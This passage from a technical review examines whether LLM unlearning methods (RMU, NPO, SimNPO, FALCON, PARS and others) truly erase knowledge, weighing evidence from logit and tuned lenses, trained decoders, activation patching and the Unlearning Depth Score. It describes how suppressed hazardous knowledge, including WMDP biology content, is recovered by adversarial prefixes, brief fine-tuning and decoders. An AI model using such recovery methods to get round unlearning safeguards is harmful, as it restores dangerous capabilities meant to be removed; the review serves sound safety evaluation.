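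On Yi-6B-Chat, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 65.4% to 27.7% and the computer security score from 42.6% to 25.3%, while MMLU fell only from 61.8% to 60.3%. RMU, tuned to protect general performance, lowered the biology and computer security scores only to 50.8% and 33.5%.

Hu and colleagues then applied the logit lens to separate components of the network, including the outputs of the attention and MLP modules. This is a sensible extension because a module might write the answer into the residual stream where something else masks it. Their plotted curves stay close to the unlearned model's score for every component and far below the original model's. They conclude that FALCON fundamentally alters the model's internal representations.

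The lens readings can't support more than that, because the lens also showed almost nothing in Zephyr-7B after RMU. A search for adversarial prefixes is better evidence. Łucki and colleagues had used one to raise their RMU model's score from 29.9% to 53.9%, whereas the same kind of search left FALCON between 27.6% and 28.9%. But Łucki and colleagues had adapted their search to the three layers that RMU trains, and the search on FALCON may have needed similar adaptation. For the resistance tests, Hu and colleagues also trained on each forget text individually to make the separation more thorough. Fine-tuning on a few unrelated examples would be the most important test, but they report recovery attempts only with the lens and the prefix searches.

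The detailed MMLU results give some reason to suspect that FALCON blocks whole subjects. Accuracy on computer security fell from 72% to 23%, which is no better than guessing, and accuracy on virology fell from 47% to 31%. A model trained without the hazardous material would still be able to answer ordinary computer security questions. The loss suggests that any input resembling the forget set now produces unusable hidden states, as with RMU.

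### Moving the intervention up and down the network

If noise in an early layer can stop the lens from recovering a fact in all later layers, the choice of layer should strongly affect the reading. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, varied the layer systematically, changing only one in each unlearning run. They wanted unlearning in a few languages to carry over to others. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions about chemistry, history and law in seven languages, then used RMU to make it unlearn the chemistry, training on English, Spanish and Portuguese.

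| Model | Chemistry, English | History and law, English | History and law, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| After fine-tuning | 86% | 84% | 58% |
| RMU at layer 2 | 2% | 63% | 1% |
| RMU at layer 9 | 2% | 77% | 49% |
| RMU at layer 16 | 0% | 79% | 56% |
| RMU at layer 30 | 86% | 84% | 58% |

The logit lens measured how much probability the intermediate layers gave to the correct answers. For English chemistry, this was 29.39% before unlearning and 29.42% after RMU at layer 30. With RMU at layers 9 and 16, the chemistry reading dropped to 1.50% for English and 1.18% for Hindi, while the readings for history and law hardly changed (from 30.05% to 29.64% in Hindi, for example). With RMU at layer 2, the damage was general, and the Hindi reading for history and law fell to 3.47%.

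Li and colleagues take the layer 30 result to mean that knowledge persists because earlier layers have already retrieved it. They take the results at layers 9 and 16 to mean that the knowledge was actually removed, but both interpretations are uncertain.

After RMU at layer 30, the model still answered 86% of the English chemistry questions correctly, the same as before, and its scores in the other languages moved by at most four points. This run probably barely changed the model. If RMU had pushed the hidden states after layer 30 to a random vector, the one remaining layer could hardly have repaired them, and the output would have been gibberish. The lens reading couldn't have changed much in any case, because training a late layer leaves the earlier states as they were, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment with athletes.

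The scores for layers 9 and 16 are too low to be explained by forgetting alone. Llama before fine-tuning, the closest thing to a retain model in the experiment, got 12% of the English chemistry questions right, while the unlearned models got 0% to 2%. They also scored below it in the other six languages, where it got 3% to 7%. A model fine-tuned only on history and law would be a better comparison, and would probably score higher still because it would have learned how to answer such questions. If the questions kept the original benchmark's four options, it could get about 25% by guessing.

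A model that had only lost its knowledge of chemistry would still give plausible answers, and some would be right by luck. A model that gets almost nothing right has more likely stopped producing usable answers to chemistry questions at all. The lens readings also support this explanation. Even a model without this knowledge would give plausible answers some probability, so a drop from 29% to near 1% is what we would expect if the state no longer encoded any answer in a form that the unembedding matrix can use.

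The drop at layers 9 and 16 fits a disrupted basis at least as well as removal, and the results for RMU in Zephyr-7B favour disruption. Unlike Łucki and colleagues, Li and colleagues could train a retain model with little compute, because the chemistry answers came from fine-tuning. They could then check whether a few history or law examples bring back the chemistry answers faster than the retain model learns them.

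Another of their experiments, which ran SimNPO with its changes confined to layer 9, could help separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the noise. SimNPO sets no random target for the hidden states, yet accuracy on chemistry fell to 0% in all seven languages, while the history and law scores were largely intact. However, they describe lens readings only for RMU. If the lens still showed the answers after SimNPO at layer 9, their absence after RMU would be due to RMU's noise. If it didn't, changing an early layer might be enough to remove the answers from the lens readings, whatever the loss. Detecting any remaining knowledge would then require a method with access to more than the unembedding directions, such as a trained decoder.

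## Can a trained decoder read what lenses and linear probes miss?

Trained decoders can produce correct answers from the hidden states of models that no longer give those answers, even after RMU, where linear probes found almost nothing. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods hide knowledge without erasing it. They may well be right, but they trained their decoders on forget-set answers and report no retain model for comparison, so some of the decoders' output may come from that training.

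### What the decoders recovered

For each unlearned model, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained one decoder per layer on 80% of the forget questions. Training ran for up to 50 passes over these questions and stopped early after three passes without improvement. To answer one of the remaining questions, the decoder picks a first token from the model's hidden state for the question. The model then processes that token, and the decoder picks the next one from the new hidden state.

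They ran this test on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 20 authors | Llama-3.2-1B | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Entailment |
| MUSE-News | Llama-2-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Word overlap |
| WMDP-Bio | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Grade from a language model |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SAM and SURE are variants of NPO, and SAM is meant to keep small weight changes from undoing the unlearning. The researchers removed the answer options from WMDP-Bio, so the model has to write the answer itself.

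The paper plots the scores by layer and describes the differences in words. On TOFU, almost all the methods left more of the answers readable in the hidden states than in the output. On MUSE-News, decoders at several layers recovered a significant part of the wording of news articles. The decoders also answered questions about the articles better than the models did, but only in the final layers. On WMDP-Bio, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO scored almost zero at the output, but the decoders still recovered substantial hazardous content.

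One MUSE-News question is about the year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. The NPO model outputs 2004, the SAM model 2001 and the SimNPO model 2000. Decoders at layer 28, three layers before the last, produce 2005 for all three.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that never saw the forget set could work out the year of the party. John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, newspapers around the world reported it, and Llama-2 very probably learned the date in pretraining. The rest of the decoders' text also raises doubts, because it has nothing to do with the party. After "2005", the SAM decoder repeats the fragment "sil", and a decoder for another model outputs "2 Silicon Valley techies", a phrase that may come from the answers the decoders trained on.

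The comparison also changes both the layer and the decoding method, because the answers at layer 28 come from trained decoders and the answers at the output come from the model's own output weights. Training a decoder in the same way at the last layer would separate these two effects. If that decoder also produced 2005, it would show that the last three layers had not removed the answer and that the model's output weights had failed to use it.

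### A direction that the output ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that such a failure is possible. Their theorem concerns the last hidden state $R$, just before the unembedding matrix, and an $\varepsilon$-insensitive direction $v$, along which the state can move with hardly any effect on the output probabilities. They split the state into parts:

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

Here $r_0$ is the average state, and $\mu_S$ is how far the answer $S$ shifts the state along $v$. Along the same direction there is random noise $\zeta$ with variance $\tau^2$, and $\xi$ contains everything perpendicular to $v$. The theorem gives two bounds on mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

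$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

$Z$ is the token the model outputs and $C$ is the text so far. $N$ is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when $\mu_S$ follows a normal distribution.

Suppose $\mu_S$ is normal with variance 15 and the noise has variance 1. The hidden state then contains at least $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 16 = 2$ bits about the answer, enough to pick one of four equally likely options. The output contains at most about 0.002 bits if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and none if $\varepsilon$ is 0.

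The first bound holds because reading the state along $v$ gives the signal $\mu_S$ plus noise, and a strong enough signal can be distinguished from the noise. The second holds because softmax cancels the change shared by all the scores, leaving at most $\varepsilon$ per unit of movement.

The proof treats everything in the hidden state except the answer's shift as noise unrelated to the prompt, but a real hidden state contains a lot of information about the prompt. The first bound is also uninformative for a fact with a fixed list of possible answers, such as an author's genre, because the entropy power of such a variable is zero. The earlier toy model supports the basic point without either bound, since its third number can carry an answer that doesn't affect the output.

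To show that unlearning produces such hidden states, researchers would have to find the direction that encodes an answer in an unlearned model and measure how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to it. Reisizadeh and colleagues do not describe such a measurement.

The theorem also has little bearing on the middle layers, where most of the decoders are. Applying the unembedding matrix at layer 10 may miss a direction that later layers convert into a score for the answer. A later layer can also cancel an answer that the unembedding matrix would have picked up earlier. So suppression in the middle of the network doesn't require a direction at the final layer that has little effect on the output.

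### What a decoder can learn from other answers

The Madrid problem, in which a probe learns a pattern from its labels, is more serious for a decoder trained on TOFU. One forget question asks what genre the invented author Ji-Yeon Park specialises in, and another asks what field her books focus on. The answer to both is leadership. With a random 80/20 split, if one question is in the test set, there is an 80% chance that the other was in the decoder's training set. The hidden state encodes her name because it is in the question, so a decoder could learn to connect the name with leadership even if the model had never read about her.

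Splitting the questions by author would prevent this, for example by training on 16 authors and testing on the other four. Retain models, which exist for both TOFU and MUSE-News, could also provide a control. Largely the same research group had already used TOFU's retain models in *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often unlearned models reveal a fact if someone samples many answers to the same question.

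Their results give a baseline for the model's own output. The table shows how often at least one sampled answer implied the correct one:

| TOFU model | 1 answer | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 84.4% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 69.2% |
| Retain | 16.9% | 56.5% |

Although the retain model never saw the facts about these authors, its single answers were right more than half as often as the original model's. With 64 attempts, it guessed most of the answers. Repeated sampling also produces correct guesses about news. When asked which number would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel, the MUSE-News retain model gave the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 samples.

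In the decoder study, the NPO model scored 18.6% at the output, the RMU model 17.4% and the SimNPO model 15.6%, against 26.7% for the original. The two studies don't match exactly, but these scores are already close to the retain model's 16.9%. A decoder score of 22% could therefore come from leftover knowledge or from a few answers the decoder learned from related questions.

The test sets are also small. With 80 TOFU questions, a score of 20% has a margin of error of about 9 points, while the original and retain models differ by only 12 points. Comparing layers on the same questions is somewhat more precise. For MUSE-News, the test set has only 20 of the 100 questions about the articles, so each is worth five points. The researchers describe only training and test questions, so they may have used the test questions to decide when to stop training, which would make the scores slightly too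 high.

### Outputs that were only partly suppressed

A decoder shows that knowledge is hidden only if it finds something that the model's output doesn't reveal. On MUSE-News, the outputs still revealed much of the knowledge. In the table, "passages" is the word overlap between the model's continuation of an article and the original, and "questions" is the overlap between its answers about the article's content and the correct ones. The last two columns give the scores after relearning, which here means 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set.

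| Method | Passages | Questions | Passages, relearned | Questions, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | not tested | not tested |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 53.4 | 73.2 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 41.5 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 47.1 | 78.9 | 52.7 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 38.7 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 45.3 |

PARS is the researchers' own method. After NPO, the score for questions was still 65% of the original model's, while the score for passages fell almost to zero. A decoder that answers the questions well is therefore partly recovering information that the model still outputs when asked directly. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the passage scores of all the methods as near zero, but those for GradDiff and SimNPO are not.

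For NPO, SURE and SAM, the passage scores are too low to reflect normal forgetting. A model that had never seen an article would still continue it in ordinary news prose and share some words with the original by chance. A score of 0.0 suggests that the output has broken down. When Reisizadeh and colleagues asked an NPO model the bus question in the 2025 study, it answered with a garbled sentence about debris. A decoder trained on real news articles can raise the score by restoring normal prose, whether or not the hidden states contain the article. Only a comparison with a retain model could show how much of the increase this explains.

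Relearning on the forget set raised GradDiff and SimNPO to 73.2 and 78.9 on passages, well above the original model's 56.3. Recovering old knowledge can't explain all of that gain, so the fine-tuning must have improved the models in some other way, probably by teaching them some of the passages. A decoder has less opportunity to learn the passages because the model's layers stay fixed and the test questions are new to it, but it trains on far more of the forget set.

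### RMU in free text

The most direct evidence on this question comes from WMDP-Bio, where the decoders recovered substantially more from the RMU model than from the SimNPO or NPO models. They did so even though RMU lowered the multiple-choice score to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, and linear probes also found little after RMU. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that linear probes can miss knowledge that a decoder can turn into text.

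The multiple-choice scores come from an earlier paper, so they and the decoder results may not come from the same trained models. This matters because NPO's effect depends heavily on how it is run. The NPO model in the 2025 study scored 26% on the same questions, about the same as guessing. When offered "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, it chose that option more than 90% of the time. Its free-text answers were gibberish.

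A decoder might recover more than a linear probe because it returns each token to the model before picking the next, whereas a probe has to identify the answer from a single hidden state. Reisizadeh and colleagues found in 2025 that once an unlearned model happens to produce the first token of a forgotten answer, it assigns much higher probability to the rest. A decoder may therefore only need to start the answer correctly, and the model's own layers can then supply the remainder. When this happens, it is good evidence that the model still stores the answer. But a decoder could also get the first token right by learning common first tokens from its training answers.

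The 2025 study also tested RMU without training anything on the answers. When the RMU model stayed close to its most probable words, its free text revealed almost nothing about WMDP-Bio. When it sampled more randomly over many attempts, a separate language model judged that more and more of its answers revealed hazardous knowledge. In one case, the RMU model picked a wrong option but gave part of the right answer in its explanation. Some of the increase may come from lucky guesses, since no retain model exists for WMDP, but none of it can come from a decoder's training.

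Results from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) give reason to doubt that free text is always the stricter test. The paper tested an RMU version of Zephyr-7B before and after fine-tuning on text that didn't contain the answers to the test questions:

| Model | Multiple choice | Free-text score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| RMU, fine-tuned | 48.1% | 2.24 |
| RMU, changed layers set to zero, then fine-tuned | 40.3% | 4.84 |

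Ordinary fine-tuning restored 83% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy but only 9% of the lost free-text score. The fine-tuned model mostly repeated a single token, so it could rank the right option first but not write a sentence. Fine-tuning after setting the layers that RMU had changed to zero restored 45% of the multiple-choice loss and 73% of the free-text loss. These tests measure the model's output, and a decoder with its own output weights may work better on a model that repeats itself. But the results show that multiple-choice and free-text tests can each miss knowledge that the other detects.

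RMU therefore probably leaves knowledge in the model that linear probes miss, especially since fine-tuning and removing RMU's noise also bring it back. It is still unknown how much of this knowledge the decoders actually read from the hidden states.

### Training a model against the decoder

PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression) adds the decoder to the unlearning objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|K|}\sum_{l \in K}\mathcal{L}_{\text{decoder}}^{(l)}(\theta, \phi^*)\right]$$

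The forget loss comes from NPO, and the retain loss is the ordinary training loss. $K$ is a set of layers, and $\phi^*$ stands for decoders that predict the forget text from those layers as well as possible. Because of the minus sign, the model lowers its total loss by making even these decoders fail. PARS used four layers in each model and added about two hours to training.

After PARS, the decoder at layer 28 failed to find the year in the stag-party example. But layer 28 is one of the four layers that PARS trained against in Llama-2-7B, so this failure is weak evidence that other methods couldn't read the answer. Relearning is a better test because it doesn't use decoders. After relearning on MUSE-News, the passage score was 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM, and the question score was 45.3 for PARS and 50.1 for SAM. PARS's scores are 35% and 10% lower than SAM's. The paper's text gives reductions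 of 61% and 19%, which its table doesn't support.

On TOFU, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4% after relearning. Before relearning, PARS scored 13.0%, which the text calls perfect forgetting even though it is above zero. Zero would be the wrong goal, however, because a retain model gets some answers right by guessing.

The objective has a similar flaw, because it rewards PARS for increasing the decoders' loss without limit, although decoders on a retain model would have only a moderately high loss. Min-K%++, a test for whether a text was in the training data, suggests that PARS overshoots. The test measures how improbable a text's least likely tokens are, and lower scores indicate less memorisation. The original TOFU model scored −1.8 and the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3, but PARS scored −104.6. A model that had never seen the text would be unlikely to score so low. Such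 an extreme score could help someone identify which texts the developer tried to remove.

### Tuned lenses on unlearned models

No published study appears to have fitted a tuned lens to an unlearned or edited model to look for leftover facts. This is surprising, because Belrose and colleagues suggested using the lens to monitor how fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states, and a public software package makes the lens easy to train.

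A tuned lens would avoid the decoder's main weakness because it is trained to match the model's own predictions on general text instead of the forget answers. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares these two kinds of training target on sequences from simple random processes, where the true next-token probabilities are known. Some lenses were trained to match these probabilities and others to match the model's output. The paper warns that a lens trained on the true probabilities may reveal mechanisms the model doesn't use, and it adds shuffled and random targets as controls. A decoder trained on correct answers carries the same risk.

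But matching the model's output also has a drawback. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps more than the logit lens does, and that its readings can resemble the final output. In an unlearned model, a suppressed answer would appear in those intermediate steps, so a tuned lens fitted on that model could miss an answer that the logit lens finds.

The nearest experiment on edited models, in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), used a different tool, a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is trained to stand in for the model's MLPs and breaks their output into separate features. When the researchers left it unchanged, a score for how well it reproduced the edited model's behaviour fell from 0.47 after one MEMIT edit to 0.36 after ten.

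Refitting also changed the transcoder's readings of the unedited model. The researchers compared the refitted and original transcoders on that model. When the transcoder had been refitted after one edit, the two gave almost identical readings, with a similarity of 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. From 50 edits on, the similarity dropped to as low as about 0.2 before partly recovering. Researchers who refit a tuned lens after unlearning could run the same check. If the refitted lens no longer finds the answers in the original model, its failure to find them in the unlearned model doesn't show that they are gone.

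## Can the rest of the network still use the fact?

The later layers can often still use the fact, at least if they come from the original model. Researchers test this by passing a hidden state from the unlearned model into the original model's later layers. These layers can often produce the forgotten answer, in some cases from states where the logit lens doesn't detect it. Lenses, probes and trained decoders can't test this because they replace the later layers with something else. But the original model still contains the fact, so its later layers may supply part of the answer.

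### Information that a probe can read and the network ignores

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of a network that adds three numbers. Its first internal unit holds the sum of the first two inputs, its second holds the sum of all three, and its third holds a copy of the last input. The output repeats the second unit. With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the units hold 7, 12 and 5. A probe can read the 7 perfectly, but changing the 7 to 100 leaves the output at 12.

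Larger networks show similar mismatches. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes. A vision transformer cuts an image into tiles and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from the hidden state of a tile containing a shape, but replacing that state with one from another image no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, yet a swap could change the answer. When Huang and Chang moved a shape's hidden state from an image with two shapes into an image with only that shape, the model answered 2.

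This result shows that what a probe finds and what the network uses can differ in two ways. The probe may find an answer that is only what *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls "leftover" information, or it may miss one that still determines the output. Counting shapes is very different from recalling facts, though, so the result doesn't show how common these mismatches are in language models.

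By definition, an unlearned model no longer outputs a suppressed fact, so its answers can't show whether the fact is still usable or just a leftover. To find out, researchers have to pass the model's hidden state to layers that, before unlearning, could produce the answer.

### Patching one model's states into another

The technique, activation patching, uses one model and two prompts in its standard form. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two landmarks. The researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the hidden state at one layer and position, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with the saved state in place of the model's own. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the saved state was enough to produce "Paris" in that context. If nothing changes, the information that distinguishes the two prompts is elsewhere.

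To study unlearning, researchers keep the prompt the same and take the hidden state from a different model. This works because the original, unlearned and retain models have the same design and share most of their training, so a state from one has at least roughly the same meaning in the others.

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) put parts of the original model back into versions of Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B that had each been made to unlearn ten well-known concepts. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors from its weight matrix, with coefficients that depend on the prompt. The researchers restored either the vectors or the coefficients and scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model's token scores match the original's again. Restoring the vectors scored below 0.001 at every layer, while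 restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more.

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changes how a model retrieves knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. The first result suggests that unlearning barely changed the vectors in ways that affect the output. The second is weaker evidence that the fact survived, because the restored coefficients come from the original model's run on the same question. By the last layers, those coefficients already reflect the original model's answer, so restoring them there comes close to giving the unlearned model the answer.

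Lee and colleagues avoid this by patching in the other direction, from the unlearned model into the original.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

The researchers calculate their Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), a number between 0 and 1, in two stages. For example, one TOFU question is about which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The researchers give the original model the question and the answer up to "the genre of", then record the log-probability it assigns to each token of "historical fiction". They supply the correct preceding text for each token, so an early mistake can't affect the rest.

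In the first stage, they run the same text through the retain model and save its hidden states after layer $l$ at the positions that predict the answer. They put these states into the original model at the same layer and run its remaining layers as usual. The average log-probability of the answer falls by $\Delta^{S1}_l$. A large fall means that, by layer $l$, the original model's state contains something about the answer that the retain model's state lacks and the later layers can't replace.

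The second stage repeats this with states from the unlearned model, which gives a fall of $\Delta^{S2}_l$. The ratio of the two falls measures how much unlearning has erased at that layer:

$$E_l = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta^{S2}_l}{\Delta^{S1}_l},\,0,\,1\right), \qquad \text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{S1}_l E_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{S1}_l}$$

The clip function keeps each ratio between 0 and 1. The sums include only layers where $\Delta^{S1}_l$ exceeds 0.05, because a ratio of two tiny numbers would be mostly noise. Layers where the retain model's state does more damage get more weight.

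At layer 13 of one unlearned model, the retain state lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned state lowered it by 0.299. By this measure, unlearning had removed about 23% (0.299/1.299) of what the original model's state contributed at that layer. If the original model had given each answer token a probability of 90%, the retain state would have cut this to about 25% and the unlearned state to about 67%.

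### How well the score separates models

Lee and colleagues evaluated the score on 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from Meta. They used eight unlearning methods with various training settings, always to forget the same 20 TOFU authors.

One of their criteria is faithfulness, how well a measure distinguishes models that know the facts from models that don't. The score is the probability that the measure correctly orders a random pair of models, one of each kind. Patching scored 0.971 and the logit lens 0.927, so patching gets about 3 pairs in 100 wrong and the logit lens about 7.

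This advantage is real but modest, and the test isn't very demanding. Truth Ratio, which only compares the output probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, scored 0.947, better than the lens. A model that can state a fact and a model that never learned it already differ in their outputs, so telling them apart is easier than detecting a fact that a model still stores but no longer outputs.

Patching has a clearer advantage in the relearning test. The researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model on the forget set for one pass and checked whether each measure's score changed more than it should. On a scale where 1 is ideal, patching scored 0.90, the logit lens 0.81 and Truth Ratio 0.23. These scores are what we would expect if brief fine-tuning mostly restores access to facts the model still held, since the output would then change a lot and the middle layers only a little.

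### An example where the lens and patching disagree

The figure for layer 13 comes from a model trained with DPO to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. The erasure score for this example was 0.80 with the logit lens, close to complete erasure, but 0.21 with patching. Lee and colleagues calculated both scores the same way, except that the lens score uses the answer's log-probability under the lens instead of after patching. The table shows how far the retain and unlearned states lowered the log-probability in each case.

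| Layer | Lens, retain | Lens, unlearned | Lens ratio | Patching, retain | Patching, unlearned | Patching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 1.00 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.00 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 1.00 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1.00 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

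The two methods must agree at layer 15, the last one, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after it. In the middle layers, the lens shows complete erasure, while patching shows very little.

Lee and colleagues' explanation is a change of basis. They argue that unlearning rotated or distorted the hidden states, so the fixed unembedding matrix can no longer decode them, but the original model's later layers still can. In the earlier toy model, this would be like moving the answer from the first number to the third, where the logit lens can't detect it but a later layer can still use it.

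The lens readings at layer 13 offer some support for this. The unlearned state lowers the answer's log-probability by 2.465, compared with 0.926 for the retain state. If unlearning had only removed the fact, the reading should be about the same as for a model that never knew it. The score doesn't show this difference because it caps the ratio at 1.

However, patching can't detect every change of basis. If unlearning moved the answer into a direction that the original model's later layers don't use, patching would miss it too, even if the unlearned model's layers had learned to use that direction.

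The last row also limits what this example can show. At layer 15, the unlearned model gives the answer's tokens an average of about 65% of their original probability, compared with 18% for the retain model. Given the words "the genre of", the unlearned model is therefore still quite likely to continue with "historical fiction". The lens readings wrongly suggested that the fact was gone, but an ordinary test of the output with the same opening words would have been enough to reveal the error.

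### Could the original model supply the answer?

Patching replaces the hidden states only at the positions where the model predicts the answer. The states for the question, including the author's name, still come from the original model, and attention in the later layers can read information from them. In the toy model, the patched state could be (0, 0, 0), which carries no information. If a later layer attends to "Madrid" and adds (2, 0, 0), the model still answers "Spain".

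The first stage of UDS largely controls for this, because the retain model's state passes through the same later layers. If those layers can supply the whole answer alone, the retain state causes no fall and UDS excludes the layer. This is probably why layers 0 to 4 are excluded in the example above. At layer 13, the fall of 1.299 remains after the later layers have contributed whatever they can.

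But the unlearned state may contain a clue that the retain state lacks. The original model learned to recognise Carmen Montenegro as a particular author, and the unlearned model may still do so, but the retain model never learned to. Suppose a late MLP in the original model uses this recognition to retrieve her genre, and unlearning disabled that step. Patching would then recover "historical fiction" from a state that only identifies the author. The low score would correctly indicate that the unlearned model isn't equivalent to the retain model, but it wouldn't show that the state encodes the genre.

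Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, raise the general objection that a model that already knows a fact may complete it after a patch. They therefore patch into the retain model, whose later layers have never learned the fact. Using Llama-3.1-8B and TOFU, they replaced the retain model's hidden state at the last position with the original model's and checked whether the retain model predicted the next token of the forgotten answer. It got 61% of these tokens right without the patch, since many words in an answer are easy to guess, and 100% with it.

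The 100% success rate isn't surprising if the patch is late enough. After the last layer, for example, the retain model does little more than apply its unembedding matrix. It is more informative that many patches succeed at earlier layers, although the layer from which they always work varies widely between tokens. From that layer on, the state contains enough information for a model without the fact to finish the answer.

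This experiment used the original model's states, so it doesn't show what survives unlearning. Patching an unlearned model's states into the retain model would combine the two approaches. If the retain model then gave the forgotten answer much more often than it does without the patch, the information would have to come from the unlearned model's states. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because those states might still contain information that only the original model can use.

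Kim and colleagues also compared how well three lenses identify the layers from which the retain model can finish the answer. The logit lens did better than the tuned and Jacobian lenses. The researchers suspect that the other two can predict the answer before the model has finished forming it. If so, they sometimes read a fact from a state that a model without the fact can't yet use. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, because the states came from the original model, whose basis hadn't changed.

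Combining two models can also cause effects that neither model shows alone. When *Represented but misread* (2026) patched states from an instruction-tuned model into its base model at layer 12, the base model's score fell to −0.48, well below the tuned model's own −0.04. A similar mismatch could affect the first stage of UDS. If a retain state lowers the answer's probability partly because it fits the original model poorly, $\Delta^{S1}$ is too large and UDS underestimates erasure. Patching retain states for facts that both models know could test for this, since the probability should fall almost not at all if there is no mismatch.

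UDS also measures only changes in log-probability. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) cautions that if a patch changes log-probability but not the top answer, this shows that the patch affects the model but not that it transfers a computation. It would help to report how often the patched model still ranks the correct answer first.

### Differences between methods and questions

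The table shows the score for each method's best training settings, which Lee and colleagues chose using other measures of forgetting, privacy and general performance.

| Method | How it trains the model | UDS |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | To imitate the original model's output, but with lower scores for the answer tokens | 0.87 |
| AltPO | To prefer a made-up alternative answer | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | To lower the answer's average log-probability per token | 0.74 |
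| IdkDPO | To prefer "I don't know" to the answer | 0.69 |
| RMU | To move middle-layer states towards a random vector | 0.67 |
| NPO | To lower the answer's probability relative to the original model | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | To increase the loss on the forget set and reduce it on the retain set | 0.52 |
| IdkNLL | To say "I don't know" | 0.25 |

The researchers suggest 0.77 as the threshold for treating the facts as erased, because it best separates models with the facts from models without them. Only UNDIAL and AltPO pass. But UNDIAL's high score alone doesn't make it a good unlearning method, because its outputs differ so much from the retain model's that tests for training data easily distinguish the two.

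UNDIAL and AltPO both train on the output, so these results give some reason to doubt that a loss based on the output will leave the middle layers unchanged. When the researchers also used UDS to choose settings, they selected a higher learning rate for NPO, and NPO's score rose by 0.20 to about 0.82. Training strength may therefore matter as much as the method.

The RMU score may overstate erasure, because RMU's noise can also disrupt the original model's later layers and so lower the answer's probability. A high score wouldn't rule out the kind of recovery that Łucki and colleagues achieved with ten unrelated examples.

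IdkNLL scores lowest, and in one such model yes-or-no questions score far higher than every other type:

| Type of answer | Questions | UDS |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |

Lee and colleagues argue that "I don't know" works as a negation of "Yes", so training on it changes deeper layers for yes-or-no questions. They say it has no such connection in meaning with a name or a title.

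A simpler explanation may be that the difference comes from the answer's position rather than its meaning. For yes-or-no questions, the answer is the first word of the response, exactly where training taught the model to begin "I don't know". For the other types, the researchers usually supply an opening such as "The author's full name is", which takes the model past the point where it would decline. Moving the "yes" or "no" to the end of a sentence would test this explanation.

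For most real facts there is no retain model, so the first stage is impossible. Lee and colleagues tried using only the second stage and averaging the falls across layers. This ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994. The close agreement is expected because the first-stage values are the same for all 150 models and mainly act as fixed weights. On its own, the second stage can show which of two unlearned models kept more of the fact, but not whether either has reached the level of a model that never knew it.

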